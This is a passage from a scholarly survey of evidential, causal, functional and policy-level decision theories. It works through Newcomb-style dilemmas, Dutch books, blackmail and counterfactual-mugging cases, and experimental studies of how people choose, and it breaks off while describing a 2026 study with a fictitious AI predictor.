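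Weatherson thinks that Ahmed's complaint also undermines the original argument from riches. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one. If this difference in belief makes a comparison unfair, one-boxers can't cite their winnings in favor of one-boxing. An evidential theorist could answer that the original argument compares two acts, and that an undecided agent can compare them using a single set of beliefs. But this answer is open to Wells's first point, that the average return on an act is its value under EDT.

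### A prize neither theory takes into account

Weatherson's own example is meant to avoid the complaint about beliefs. Only the chooser sees how a fair coin lands, and she then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon tries to guess the coin from her announcement. Before the toss, the demon also predicted, almost perfectly, what she would announce after heads and what she would announce after tails. These are her payoffs in units of utility:

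| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, she says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

The demon wants to guess correctly, and guesses at random if her announcement is uninformative or unexpected. After heads, she should say "Up" on any theory. After tails, EDT recommends "Down". If she says "Down", the demon foresaw it and can tell that the coin landed tails, so she gets 44. If she says "Up", the demon foresaw that she would say it however the coin landed and guesses at random, so she gets 34 on average. But if she says "Down" after tails, "Up" reveals heads, so she gets only 40 after heads and averages 42 overall.

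A causal theory that Gallow defends considers both predictions for each act. "Up" is worth 34 if the demon foresaw "Up" and 40 if it foresaw "Down", a total of 74. "Down" is worth 22 and 44, a total of 66. A follower of this theory therefore says "Up" after tails as well as heads, and the demon can only guess at random. She gets 220 on average after heads and 34 after tails, so her overall average is 127, three times what EDT's follower gets. (Causal theorists don't all agree about such cases. Weatherson divides their theories into four groups, one of which recommends "Down" here, as EDT does.)

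The difference in wealth depends on the prize of 400. If the prize were below 60, the agent who follows EDT would be richer. But the chooser can win it only after heads, when the theories agree, and its size doesn't affect what either theory recommends after tails. Weatherson infers that defenders of EDT can't use the argument from riches, because a payoff that neither theory takes into account can determine which theory the argument favors. He does not think his example refutes EDT.

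He says that both choosers have the same beliefs when the coin lands tails, because both know they would have said "Up" after heads. They do have the same beliefs about heads, but a chooser who knows which theory she follows will also have a view about what the demon predicted for tails. The two choosers will differ on this, so Ahmed's complaint may have some merit.

### The captive and the colored lights

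Isaacs and Levinstein's case Torture involves no outside predictor. A captive, John, faces torture if his captors' fair coin landed tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that matches the coin 90% of the time, and he forgets each round afterwards. He can pay $1 to rig the light. He now sees a red light, which indicates tails, and he is certain that he always responds to red in the same way.

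Under EDT, John should pay because his probability of torture is 90% if he doesn't and between 50% and 90% if he does. If he pays, the probability is 50% when the lights are green and then red, because both lights are then genuine evidence and cancel out. It is 90% when both are red, because only the first light is then evidence. If this is the second round, paying the dollar won't even change a light.

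This calculation depends on the earlier disputed assumption about updating. On the rival view, John learns from seeing red only that he sees red at least once, and his probability of torture is about 84% whether he pays or not. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by making the lights look different. A second fair coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. In this version, John sees a dim red light.

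The figures are easiest to follow with 2,000 captives who always pay and 2,000 who never do. In each group the coin lands tails for 1,000. Of these, 500 get the dim light first, and 450 of them see red. The other 500 get it second. If they never pay, 450 of them see red too. If they always pay, 450 have already seen a bright red light and rigged the device, and 45 of the remaining 50 see red anyway, which makes 495. The same reasoning gives the numbers for heads:

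| | Always pay | Never pay |
|---|---|---|
| Coin landed tails, sees a dim red light | 945 | 900 |
| Coin landed heads, sees a dim red light | 145 | 100 |
| Total who see a dim red light | 1,090 | 1,000 |
| Chance of torture for those who see it | 86.7% | 90% |
| Chance of torture for the whole group | 50% | 50% |

If the device is rigged, 45 more people who will be tortured and 45 more who will go free see a dim red light. The light is therefore a weaker sign of torture for payers, though the captors torture just as many of them. Under EDT, John should pay for this difference of 3.3 percentage points, even if he ends up paying twice, as long as torture would be worse for him than losing about $60.

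Isaacs and Levinstein say that all the major views about this kind of uncertainty give the same new figures, because John has the same number of experiences whatever happens. But he has to treat his response to a dim red light as evidence of his response to a bright one. A dollar paid after a dim light can affect only a bright light, so if his two responses were unrelated, paying now would give him no evidence about whether he had rigged the light in front of him.

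The correlation comes from John's knowledge that he would behave the same way in the same situation, as people often do. Isaacs and Levinstein say he needn't be completely certain of this. Readers who object to the memory loss can replace the two rounds with twins who are sure to choose alike. Eells's defense doesn't seem to help either, because the news is about what John does and not about the desires behind it.

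Jeffrey's ratifiability test might help. Once John has finally decided to pay, he already believes that he pays whenever he sees red, so he would lose no good news by keeping the dollar through some slip. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that such a test would plausibly change EDT's advice, but they reject it because it sometimes rules out every option.

They then give their own version of the argument from riches. People who don't pay are better off on average, since they face torture just as often and keep their money. Everyone can see this, so EDT commits anyone in John's position to the foreseeably worse option. They compare John to someone with migraines who gets a warning the day before each one. For an extra fee, the company that sends the warnings will also send false ones at random, so that each warning is less alarming. EDT wouldn't recommend buying this service, because the risk of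 a migraine is the same with or without it. But someone who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that she had bought it, and John in effect pays a dollar for news of that kind.

An evidential theorist can adapt Ahmed and Price's reply to Arntzenius and say that, among captives who have seen what John has seen, the captors torture a smaller share of the payers. This reply is less convincing here than it was for the baseball bets, because the bettors did nothing to affect which message they heard, while the payers brought 90 extra people into the comparison by rigging the device. The rigging lowers the rate of torture among payers who see a dim red light without helping any of them.

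### White rooms and black rooms

Conitzer had already described a related problem for EDT. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one although together they guarantee a loss. In Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, a woman called Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory on Tuesday of the day before. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. Another makes Tuesday's room either gray or the opposite of Monday's color. A bookmaker offers her these bets:

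- Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is gray.
- Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is not gray.

If she accepts all the bets, she loses 2 overall whether or not Tuesday's room is gray. If it is gray, she gains 22 on the first bet and loses 24 on the only other one. If it isn't, she loses 20 on the first bet and gains 9 on each of the other two.

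The first bet is favorable on its own, so both theories recommend it. When she wakes in a white room, she is two-thirds confident that Tuesday's room is not gray. The white and black rooms are mirror images, so accepting the bet here is strong evidence that she accepts it in a black room too. Under EDT the bet is worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so an EDT agent accepts. A CDT agent counts only the current bet, which costs 24 and returns 2/3 × 33 = 22 on average, so she refuses.

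Yet before the experiment, a plan to accept this bet every time is worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3. Conitzer attributes the discrepancy to a biased sample. In the white room, Beauty's EDT calculation includes her choices in black rooms only in the possibilities where she visits both a white and a black room, which are the ones where the bet pays. She would lose money in a black room if a gray one followed it, but seeing white rules out that possibility.

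Beauty could avoid the loss by refusing to treat her choice in one room as evidence about the other. Conitzer thinks this would be unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we should expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we know of a relevant difference between the two sides. Conitzer also describes a version without memory loss, in which two women with a joint account make the bets in separate rooms. He is more cautious about this version because several rational people can do badly together, as Lewis's prisoners do. The two women, however, want exactly the same thing.

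He also doubts that the argument applies where an act is evidence of a lesion or a demon's prediction, and suggests that EDT's defenders might retreat to a theory restricted to such cases. CDT's followers can also be Dutch-booked. Conitzer's example is a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Philosophers disagree about whether her probability of heads on waking should be one half or one third. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) presents a Dutch book against causal theorists who say one third. Christopher Hitchcock had already given one against those who say one half, so the paper concludes that the two together count against CDT itself. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the answer of one half and argues that CDT is unsuitable for the problem.

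### Whose winnings to compare

A fair test of which agents end up richer has to compare people who are alike in the right respects, and the two sides disagree about what those are. Causal theorists want to compare people who are alike in everything they can't influence, including what is in the box, while evidential theorists want to compare people who are alike in everything they know. Each choice settles the result in advance. Among people who share an agent's knowledge, the average winnings from an act are the conditional expectation that an agent following EDT maximizes. A test that holds fixed whatever people can't influence measures the quantity that an agent following CDT maximizes. Neither test gives the other side a reason to change its mind, which supports Lewis's view that the argument ends in a standoff.

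Giving everyone the same rules isn't enough to make a test neutral. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* discusses a betting game in which causal theorists lose $5 each while evidential theorists gain $5 on average. The game pairs causal theorists with each other and evidential theorists with each other, so the two groups face different situations. A causal theorist with an evidential partner would win $15 on average. With a causal partner, the best she can do is lose $5, because her other choice has an expected loss of $15.

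Greene proposes a third comparison, between people who use different decision theories. He judges a theory as one would judge a drug, by what happens to people who take it. The predictor's reaction to the theory then counts as one of its effects, so a causal theorist can't dismiss it as bad luck. EDT does better than CDT on this test when the second box is closed. But when both boxes are transparent, followers of either theory usually leave with $1,000, while someone who would leave the $1,000 behind usually ends up richer. EDT also does worse than CDT in Torture, where its followers pay and gain nothing by it.

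This comparison seems the fairest of the three for someone choosing a theory before anybody has predicted anything, because it doesn't assume either theory's way of evaluating an act. It is less clear that it should guide someone who already has a red light or an open box in front of her. Weatherson objects that under both EDT and CDT, her choice at that point doesn't depend on which theory she would have been best off adopting originally. Anyone who thinks it should depend on that has a reason to evaluate whole policies, and so to give up both theories in their usual form.

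## Choosing a policy instead of an act, 2004 to 2026

Policy-level EDT is the rule that an agent should follow the policy with the highest conditional expected utility, judged before she has observed anything. It keeps Jeffrey's formula but applies it to policies. Let π be a policy, let w be a complete way that things might turn out, and let P be her probabilities before any observation. Then:

V(π) = Σ P(w | π) × u(w)

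When she observes something, she does what the best policy prescribes for that observation, without recalculating.

Parfit's hitchhiker is a simple example. Suppose that dying in the desert is worth zero and surviving is worth $1,000,000, and that the driver judges 99% of travelers correctly, whether or not they would pay. Then:

- V(pay on arrival) = 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010
- V(refuse on arrival) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

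Policy-level EDT therefore recommends paying the driver in town, whereas ordinary EDT recommends refusing. A policy-level agent in town knows she is safe, but she still compares the two policies using the probabilities she had in the desert.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that selecting a policy can't turn out worse than reacting to each observation as it comes. Any way of reacting is itself a policy, so an agent who selects policies can choose it if it is the best one, whereas an agent who only reacts can't always match the best policy. The argument is right if policies are valued before any observation. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should keep her money will answer that policies should no longer be valued that way once she is in town.

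### Satan's apple

Philosophers had approached the same idea through *binding*, the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to a future course of action. In 2004 Arntzenius, Elga and John Hawthorne described agents who end up badly off because they can't bind themselves. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) retells their story of Satan's apple.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the first is worth 1/2 and the second 1/4. If she accepts infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. She regards each choice as independent of the others. Accepting one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so EDT and CDT both recommend accepting every piece.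 If she does, she gains 1 from the apple and loses 10 from the expulsion, which leaves her 9 worse off than if she had eaten nothing.

If Eve could bind herself, she could commit to taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping. She would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that being able to bind oneself can be extremely useful, and that Eve's misfortune is no objection to standard decision theory. Meacham uses the name "Binding Principle" for the general claim that counterintuitive results don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves.

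The principle would help EDT more than CDT. An EDT agent who could bind herself would commit to taking one box before looking into the transparent boxes, and to betting on the Yankees before hearing whether she will win her bet, so neither case would count against EDT. But if the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its prediction before a CDT agent was born, she would see no point in binding herself to take one box and would still get only $1,000.

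Meacham rejects the principle. In his view, an agent who can bind herself faces a different decision with more options, and doing well there doesn't excuse a theory for doing badly in the original one. Likewise, we don't excuse a theory's bad advice because omniscient agents would escape it. He grants that a theory would have an excuse if no rule could avoid disaster without binding. But an agent can avoid disaster without binding if her rule is to do what she would have bound herself to do.

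Meacham called this rule *committal* decision theory in his 2009 draft. It is now usually called *cohesive* decision theory. It evaluates what he calls comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem, using the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. It has an evidential version, which is policy-level EDT, and a causal one. An agent can follow it without having made any plan beforehand. Eve need never have thought about apples before Satan arrived. (No finite number of pieces is the best, since one more would always be better, so Meacham lets her settle for a number that is good enough.)

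He also considers whether a theory recommends itself, a question Skyrms raised in 1982. Suppose an agent expects to keep her values, learn in the ordinary way and follow her theory without lapses. In the transparent-box case, EDT implies that she would do better by following a different rule, and CDT implies the same in the case of Satan's apple. An agent who evaluates whole strategies has no such reason to want a different rule.

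The assumption about lapses matters in another of Meacham's examples, in which an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. Ordinary EDT recommends staying at home because it takes into account what she will probably do at the bar. Cohesive decision theory's recommendation is a serious problem for anyone who wants the theory to guide real people. A defender could restrict the choice to policies that the agent would actually carry out, but would have to explain why the hitchhiker's temptation to keep her money doesn't rule out the policy of paying.

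### Two separate changes

In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory. According to Soares and Fallenstein, it combines two ideas. The first is to choose a policy before updating on any observation, which is why they call such theories *updateless*. The second is to suppose that one's decision algorithm gives a different output wherever it runs, instead of supposing a different physical act. They credit the second idea to Yudkowsky and Spohn, who arrived at it independently.

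Their retro blackmail case shows that the first idea is not enough on its own. An updateless version of CDT recommends refusing to pay an ordinary blackmailer who predicts well, because a policy of refusing causes fewer threats. But it recommends paying in retro blackmail, because the researcher already has the system's original code. Policy-level EDT recommends refusing, because adopting that policy is evidence of what the researcher will conclude from the code.

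An agent therefore has to decide when to evaluate her options and which correlations to count. Ordinary EDT and policy-level EDT count the same kind of correlation but evaluate options at different times. They lead to the same choice in the original Newcomb's problem because the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing.

### How good the blackmailer has to be

Policy-level theories recommend refusing to give in to threats only if mistaken threats are very rare, despite the theories' reputation for refusal. In mechanical blackmail, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than 0.1% of the people who would refuse.

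Yudkowsky and Soares give an example on each side of this threshold, but one of their figures must be a misprint. They correctly say that an FDT agent refuses if the error rate is 0.09%. They also say that she pays if it is 0.011%, but refusers would then lose only $110 on average. An error rate of 0.11% would fit their payoffs, since refusers would lose $1,100 on average, compared with $1,000 for payers.

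If the blackmailer were only as accurate as the hitchhiker's driver, at 99% for both payers and refusers, policy-level EDT would recommend paying, as ordinary EDT does. Payers would be threatened 99% of the time and lose $990 on average, while refusers would be threatened 1% of the time and lose $10,000 on average. Refusing becomes the better policy only when accuracy exceeds about 99.9%, compared with 50.05% for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because a refuser who is threatened by mistake loses a thousand times the payment.

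### When the predictor is uninformed

If the prediction doesn't depend on her policy at all, an agent gains nothing by evaluating policies instead of acts. Suppose that each observation o is equally probable whichever policy she follows, and that what happens after it depends only on the act π(o) that her policy prescribes there. Then:

V(π) = Σ P(o) × V(π(o) | o)

P(o) is the same for every policy, so she can maximize the sum by choosing the best act for each observation separately, as ordinary EDT already does.

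The table applies this to five dilemmas. Its last column shows how much more the recommended policy is worth than the alternative when the predictor is uninformed.

| Problem | Policy for an informed predictor | Policy for an uninformed predictor | Advantage when uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | Take both boxes | $1,000 |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take one box | Take both boxes | $1,000 × chance that the second box is full |
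| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay | Refuse | $1,000 × chance of a ride |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Refuse | $1,000 × chance of a letter |
| Mechanical blackmail | Refuse, if mistaken threats are rare enough | Pay | $999,000 × chance of a threat |

The third column matches ordinary EDT's advice about uninformed predictors in every row. With informed predictors, the two rules give the same advice only in Newcomb's problem. Policy-level EDT advises against paying in response to the termite letter because, before any letter arrives, her policy is no evidence about termites. It would recommend paying the mechanical blackmailer if the program started at random, since her policy would then not affect whether she was threatened, and paying would save her $999,000.

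### Policies that use chance

A policy can also assign probabilities to acts, and this allows a more general test of how informed a predictor has to be. Sjölander considers agents who take both boxes with probability p. He assumes that everyone with the same p has the same probability of being predicted to two-box, which he writes as q(p). If the small prize is x and the large one is z, then the average winnings are:

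xp + z × (1 − q(p))

Suppose p rises by a small amount d. The agent gains x × d from taking the small prize more often, and loses z × q′(p) × d because the large prize is there less often. Here q′(p) is the slope of q, or how fast the predicted probability of two-boxing changes with the policy's own probability of it. Raising p therefore pays when

q′(p) < x/z

and lowering it pays when the slope is greater than x/z. With Newcomb's prizes, x/z is 0.001.

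For a predictor who predicts each act with 99% accuracy, q(p) = 0.01 × (1 − p) + 0.99p = 0.01 + 0.98p. The slope is 0.98 everywhere, which is the prediction difference from the original problem, so the best policy is never to take both boxes. For an uninformed predictor, the slope is zero and the best policy is always to take both.

Other predictors may respond to some changes in p more than to others. Suppose a predictor always predicts whichever act is more likely. Its slope is zero except at p = 0.5, where the prediction suddenly changes. Someone who takes both boxes with probability 0.49 will find the million every time and collect the extra thousand almost half the time, for an average of $1,000,490. (Nozick prevented this by having the being leave the box empty if it expected her to choose at random.)

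When the slope is sometimes above x/z and sometimes below it, Sjölander says that the best policy is the one at which the two are equal. This is true if the slope increases with p throughout. If q(p) = p², for example, the slope is 2p, which equals 0.001 when p is 0.0005. A person who takes both boxes one time in 2,000 then gets 25 cents more on average than one who never does. But if the slope decreases with p throughout, the policy at which the two are equal is the worst one. If q(p) = 2p − p², the slope equals 0.001 when p is 0.9995, and that policy yields $999.75 on average. Always taking both boxes would yield $1,000, and never taking both would yield $1,000,000.

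Sjölander's q describes what would happen if somebody changed how people decide, for example by teaching them a decision theory. In policy-level EDT, q is the probability of each prediction *given* that the agent has a certain policy. The two differ when the agent's policy is evidence of a trait that the predictor uses but that the policy doesn't influence.

### Conditioning on a policy and intervening on a procedure

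FDT does not count such evidence. Under FDT, an agent evaluates an act by imagining that its decision procedure outputs that act, and changing only what depends on the output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and a good predictor to two calculators working out the same sum on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine that 6,288 + 1,048 has different answers in the two places. If both calculators happen to be pink, though, imagining the first as green is no reason to imagine the second as green. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the two answers *subjunctive dependence*, and say it distinguishes a prediction from a lesion.

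They write the rule in the notation of causal graphs:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here x is what the agent has observed, P contains her probabilities, V is her utility and G is a graph of what depends on what. The *do* means she intervenes on the output instead of conditioning on it. Her observation determines which output she intervenes on, but she doesn't use it to rule out possibilities. When she sees two full transparent boxes, for example, she asks what would follow if her procedure's output for that observation were "take one". The formula evaluates one output at a time. In a note, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that evaluates whole policies, but the choice of version makes no difference to the problems in their paper.

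FDT and policy-level EDT agree about all five dilemmas in the table when the only correlation comes from somebody predicting the agent's procedure. They can disagree about the smoking lesion. If having a policy of smoking is evidence of the lesion, policy-level EDT may recommend refraining. FDT recommends smoking, because the lesion doesn't depend on what the procedure recommends.

They can also disagree about Wells's observer, who fills the box for people with blue eyes. In a version with the same figures as before, the 80% of blue-eyed people and 20% of others who take one box have a policy of doing so whatever their eye color, and the rest have a policy of taking both. Before an agent knows her eye color, a policy of taking one box is worth about $794,000 to her and a policy of taking both about $207,000, so policy-level EDT recommends one box. Once she looks in a mirror, her policy gives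 her no further evidence about her eye color, but she still follows the policy and gives up $1,000. Ordinary EDT recommends taking both boxes once she has looked, and FDT recommends taking both throughout.

This result is awkward for policy-level EDT because self-knowledge was the evidential theorist's best reply to cases like the smoking lesion, and an agent who evaluates policies as if she didn't yet have that knowledge may lose the benefit of it. The problem arises only when the policy itself is correlated with the trait. If people of every eye color are equally likely to have each policy, there is no problem, even if their acts differ depending on what they see in the mirror.

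FDT gives better advice here, but applying it takes more than conditional probabilities. An agent also has to know what depends on the output of her decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory method for working this out, and they call it perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

Schwarz doubts that the required supposition makes sense. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then "FDT recommends two boxes in this problem" is a mathematical falsehood. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including both that the second box is empty and that it contains a million. He also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem may assume that its answers to all the others stay the same. If not, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in some unrelated problem.

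Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the general worry about impossible suppositions by arguing that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This shows that people can reason usefully about claims they haven't settled, but it is less clear that it helps an agent who has already worked out what FDT recommends and must suppose that FDT recommends something else.

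Schwarz suggests an easier supposition: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." Agents who choose A and agents who don't are both possible, so the supposition is never impossible. An agent who conditioned on it, using her probabilities from before any observation, would follow something close to policy-level EDT. She would also face the eye color problem again, since the kind of agent she is may be evidence of many things that don't depend on it.

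### Refusing when payment would help

Schwarz's objection that FDT agents would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer $1 also applies to policy-level EDT. If ruin costs $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million refusers. A blackmailer that accurate is possible, but a policy-level agent would pay almost any blackmailer she could actually meet.

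MacAskill's 2019 critique of FDT contains a case in which following the best policy is fatal. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one is free, and the right one costs $100. A predictor, long dead, simulated her to find out which she would take. It put a bomb in the left box if it expected her to take the right one, and otherwise put nothing in either. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent finds a note saying that the predictor expected her to take the right box, and she can see the bomb in the left one. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

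Ordinary EDT and CDT both recommend paying $100 to take the right box. But a policy of always taking the left box is free and leads to death only once in 10²⁴ cases, while a policy of always taking the right box almost always costs $100. If the agent values avoiding death by burning at more than $100 × 10²⁴, she should adopt the policy of taking the right box. Policy-level EDT and FDT recommend taking the left box for any ordinary value she places on her life, even though she can see the bomb.

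Practically everyone with this policy saves $100 and never sees a bomb, as a defender can point out, but the agent in the story knows that she is the exception. The hitchhiker who pays in town is at least alive because she is a person who pays, whereas the agent who takes the bomb gets only the explosion from her policy. Anyone who finds it obvious that the agent should pay the $100 instead has to reject the hitchhiker's reasoning as it stands, because the same reasoning, with different stakes, leads to taking the bomb.

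Another defense is that the agent may not know she is the exception. A reader of Schwarz's post quotes a reply to him arguing that the person who receives the blackmailer's demand may be a hypothetical version of herself that the blackmailer is considering, and very likely is if she refuses. Soares and Fallenstein similarly describe a policy-selecting agent as behaving as though it couldn't tell whether it was really observing the virus or only appearing in the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

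He is right if a prediction is just a set of notes. If the predictor runs a simulation detailed enough to have experiences, as MacAskill's might, the agent has reason to doubt that she is the original. But ordinary EDT can take that doubt into account. Taking the left box would be strong evidence that she is the simulation and that she is saving the real person $100. An agent who cares about that person could take the left box without evaluating policies. The doubt therefore doesn't support policy-level EDT in the cases where it was supposed to differ from ordinary EDT.

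Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly from its results. They claim that it does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in it. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, if someone punished every agent who acted as an FDT agent would, the punishment would depend only on behavior, but an FDT agent would always lose.

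Schwarz replies that this standard is tailored to FDT. A causal theorist would say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the payoff depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they arose. On that test, selfish CDT agents usually do better, because they pay a blackmailer who has already threatened them and take both boxes when both are full. As with the hitchhiker, the disagreement is about whether to compare agents' results from the moment they face the decision or from before others predict what they will do.

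### How much to forget

Someone who accepts the policy-level approach still has to decide how much of her knowledge to set aside when evaluating policies, a question the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pressed. The answer matters in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on tails. Suppose the coin has landed tails. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 when judged from before the toss, but −$100 when judged from any time after she learned the result.

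Now suppose that the toss took place before she was born and that she has known the result for as long as she has had beliefs. Meacham lists several ways to understand the initial probabilities in his rule. They could be the first ones the agent ever had, which in her case already reflect the result, so she refuses. Or they could be the ones she ought to have if she had no evidence, in which case she pays. For agents who don't remember their initial probabilities, he offers a variant that uses their present values and their best estimate of those probabilities.

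Schwarz's Procreation case, an objection to FDT, illustrates how much the second option requires her to set aside. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. Agents who follow CDT don't have children and have much better lives. A critic in the comments replies that an endless line of such fathers is impossible, but Schwarz intends a version in which the father's choice is only probably the same.

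Policy-level EDT gives the same advice as FDT if the man ignores the fact that he exists, because his policy is then evidence about his father's. If he takes that fact into account, his birth is certain whichever policy he has, and the best policy is to have no children. So policy-level EDT gives Schwarz's absurd result only if the man ignores his own existence, just as it gives the result many people want for the hitchhiker only if she ignores being in town. Policy-level EDT contains no principle that permits ignoring one fact but not the other.

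Meacham's rule requires an agent to act on probabilities she no longer has. He argues that critics who assume a reasonable act must maximize expected utility by her present probabilities are assuming that the rule is false. He adds that the rule takes account of what she has learned, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different beliefs. This shows that the rule is consistent, but not which initial probabilities to use, and the rule's advice often depends on them.

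People still disagreed in 2026 about whether an agent evaluating a policy can disregard logical facts she has learned, as she can disregard observations. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of π and asks for the $100 if the digit is odd. Before calculating the digit, she gives odd and even equal probability, and a policy of paying again looks worth $4,950. Then she works out that the digit is odd. To evaluate the policy as before, she has to give a probability of one half to the digit being even, which she has proved false. If she also remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the digit is odd, her probabilities are incoherent. Schwarz raises a similar worry about FDT.

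She could use the probabilities she had just before the calculation, as people do when they bet on sums they haven't worked out. But comparing policies also takes calculation, and she learns a logical fact at each step. She needs enough of these facts to tell what a policy would lead to, but if she uses too many, her choice may depend on one she would have been better off not working out.

The same difficulty affects the original Newcomb's problem, although it contains no observation to set aside. If a predictor has followed an agent's reasoning, the correlation between her choice and the prediction can disappear when she learns what that reasoning concludes, which is a logical fact. Policy-level EDT as defined here has her set aside only observations, so it can't restore the correlation. FDT keeps the dependence by having her suppose a different output even when she knows the real one, the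 supposition Schwarz finds unintelligible.

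## How people and learning programs act when predicted, 1992 to 2026

Psychologists have put Newcomb's problem to people who have never studied decision theory, and computer scientists have written programs that face a predictor repeatedly. These studies can show whether a supposed prediction changes people's choices, and which learning methods lead a program to take one box or both. They can't show directly how anyone ought to choose, since people often choose badly and a program does whatever its design and rewards lead it to do.

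Most of the studies record only what subjects choose, so they don't show whether someone who takes one box, as EDT recommends, used EDT's reasoning. She may have had other reasons, or past rewards may have trained her to take one box whatever she thinks about it.

### People who had not studied the problem

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews the earlier experiments and adds two more. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Larson found that 17 of 19 people would take one box, but it was unclear whether the participants understood that their choice couldn't influence the prediction. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to make this clearer by making the predictor a fictitious computer program that worked from an existing database. Of 40 people, 26 took one box and 14 took both.

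Shafir and Tversky thought that nobody has grounds for taking one box unless causation can run backward. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), they discuss "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something although they don't believe that they can. This may describe some of the 26 who took one box. But someone who treated her choice as evidence of the prediction would also have taken one box, without any magical thinking, and we can't tell the two apart from their choices alone.

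The experiments in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* use a game show. The host offers a contestant $1,000, which she can take or refuse. A machine that has made two million predictions without a mistake has already put $1,000,000 in her bank account if it predicted that she would refuse. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to taking one box. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused it (85%). In the second, 31 of 92 did (34%).

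The researchers had changed three things in between. They added a sentence saying that the machine collects its information before the contestant arrives. They asked comprehension questions meant to cover all four combinations of choice and prediction, instead of only the two in which the machine is right. They recruited people through a different website. They suspect that the questions made the most difference, because Shafir and Tversky's description was much like the added sentence and most people still took one box. Someone who has to work out what she would get if the machine were wrong may notice that the million is either already in her account or not.

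The experiments can't confirm this, because all three changes came at once. The researchers also excluded about 71% of the people they recruited each time, mainly through attention checks and comprehension questions, so the harder questions may have selected a different kind of participant. But if such small changes can move the result by 51 percentage points, neither majority is good evidence of a settled intuition about which act is rational.

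Participants also imagined waking up the next morning, unable to remember what they had decided, and said what they would prefer to learn. A causal theorist who took the thousand should hope to learn that she refused it, because people who refuse are almost certainly rich. Yet of the 61 people who took the thousand in the second experiment, 56 preferred to learn that they had taken it. They gave CDT's answer without the distinction between good news and good effects that causal theorists use to defend it. (Some of them may have understood the question as asking whether they stood by their choice.)

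The researchers also tested whether people who take both boxes care less about the past in general. Thinking that the money is already there or not resembles thinking that a past pain is over. They found no connection. In the second experiment, 38% of two-boxers and 42% of one-boxers preferred their pains to be in the past and their pleasures in the future.

In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 40% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes and about 31% towards taking one. The rest were undecided, didn't know the problem or held some other view. Those who favor one box don't necessarily support EDT, because functional decision theory, policy-level EDT and several other theories also recommend it. A question about the termite letter would better identify EDT's supporters, since EDT recommends paying, while functional decision theory and policy-level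 EDT recommend refusing.

### A prediction that nobody made

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested a version of Newcomb's problem in four preregistered online studies with 1,305 people. One box always contained $1. The second contained $3 if the predictor expected the participant to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. Some participants read that an AI system had predicted their choice, and others read that a random device had determined what was in the second box. The studies didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, and it made no real predictions. In the first study, it always "predicted" that participants would take one box, so those who did got $3 and those who took both got $4.

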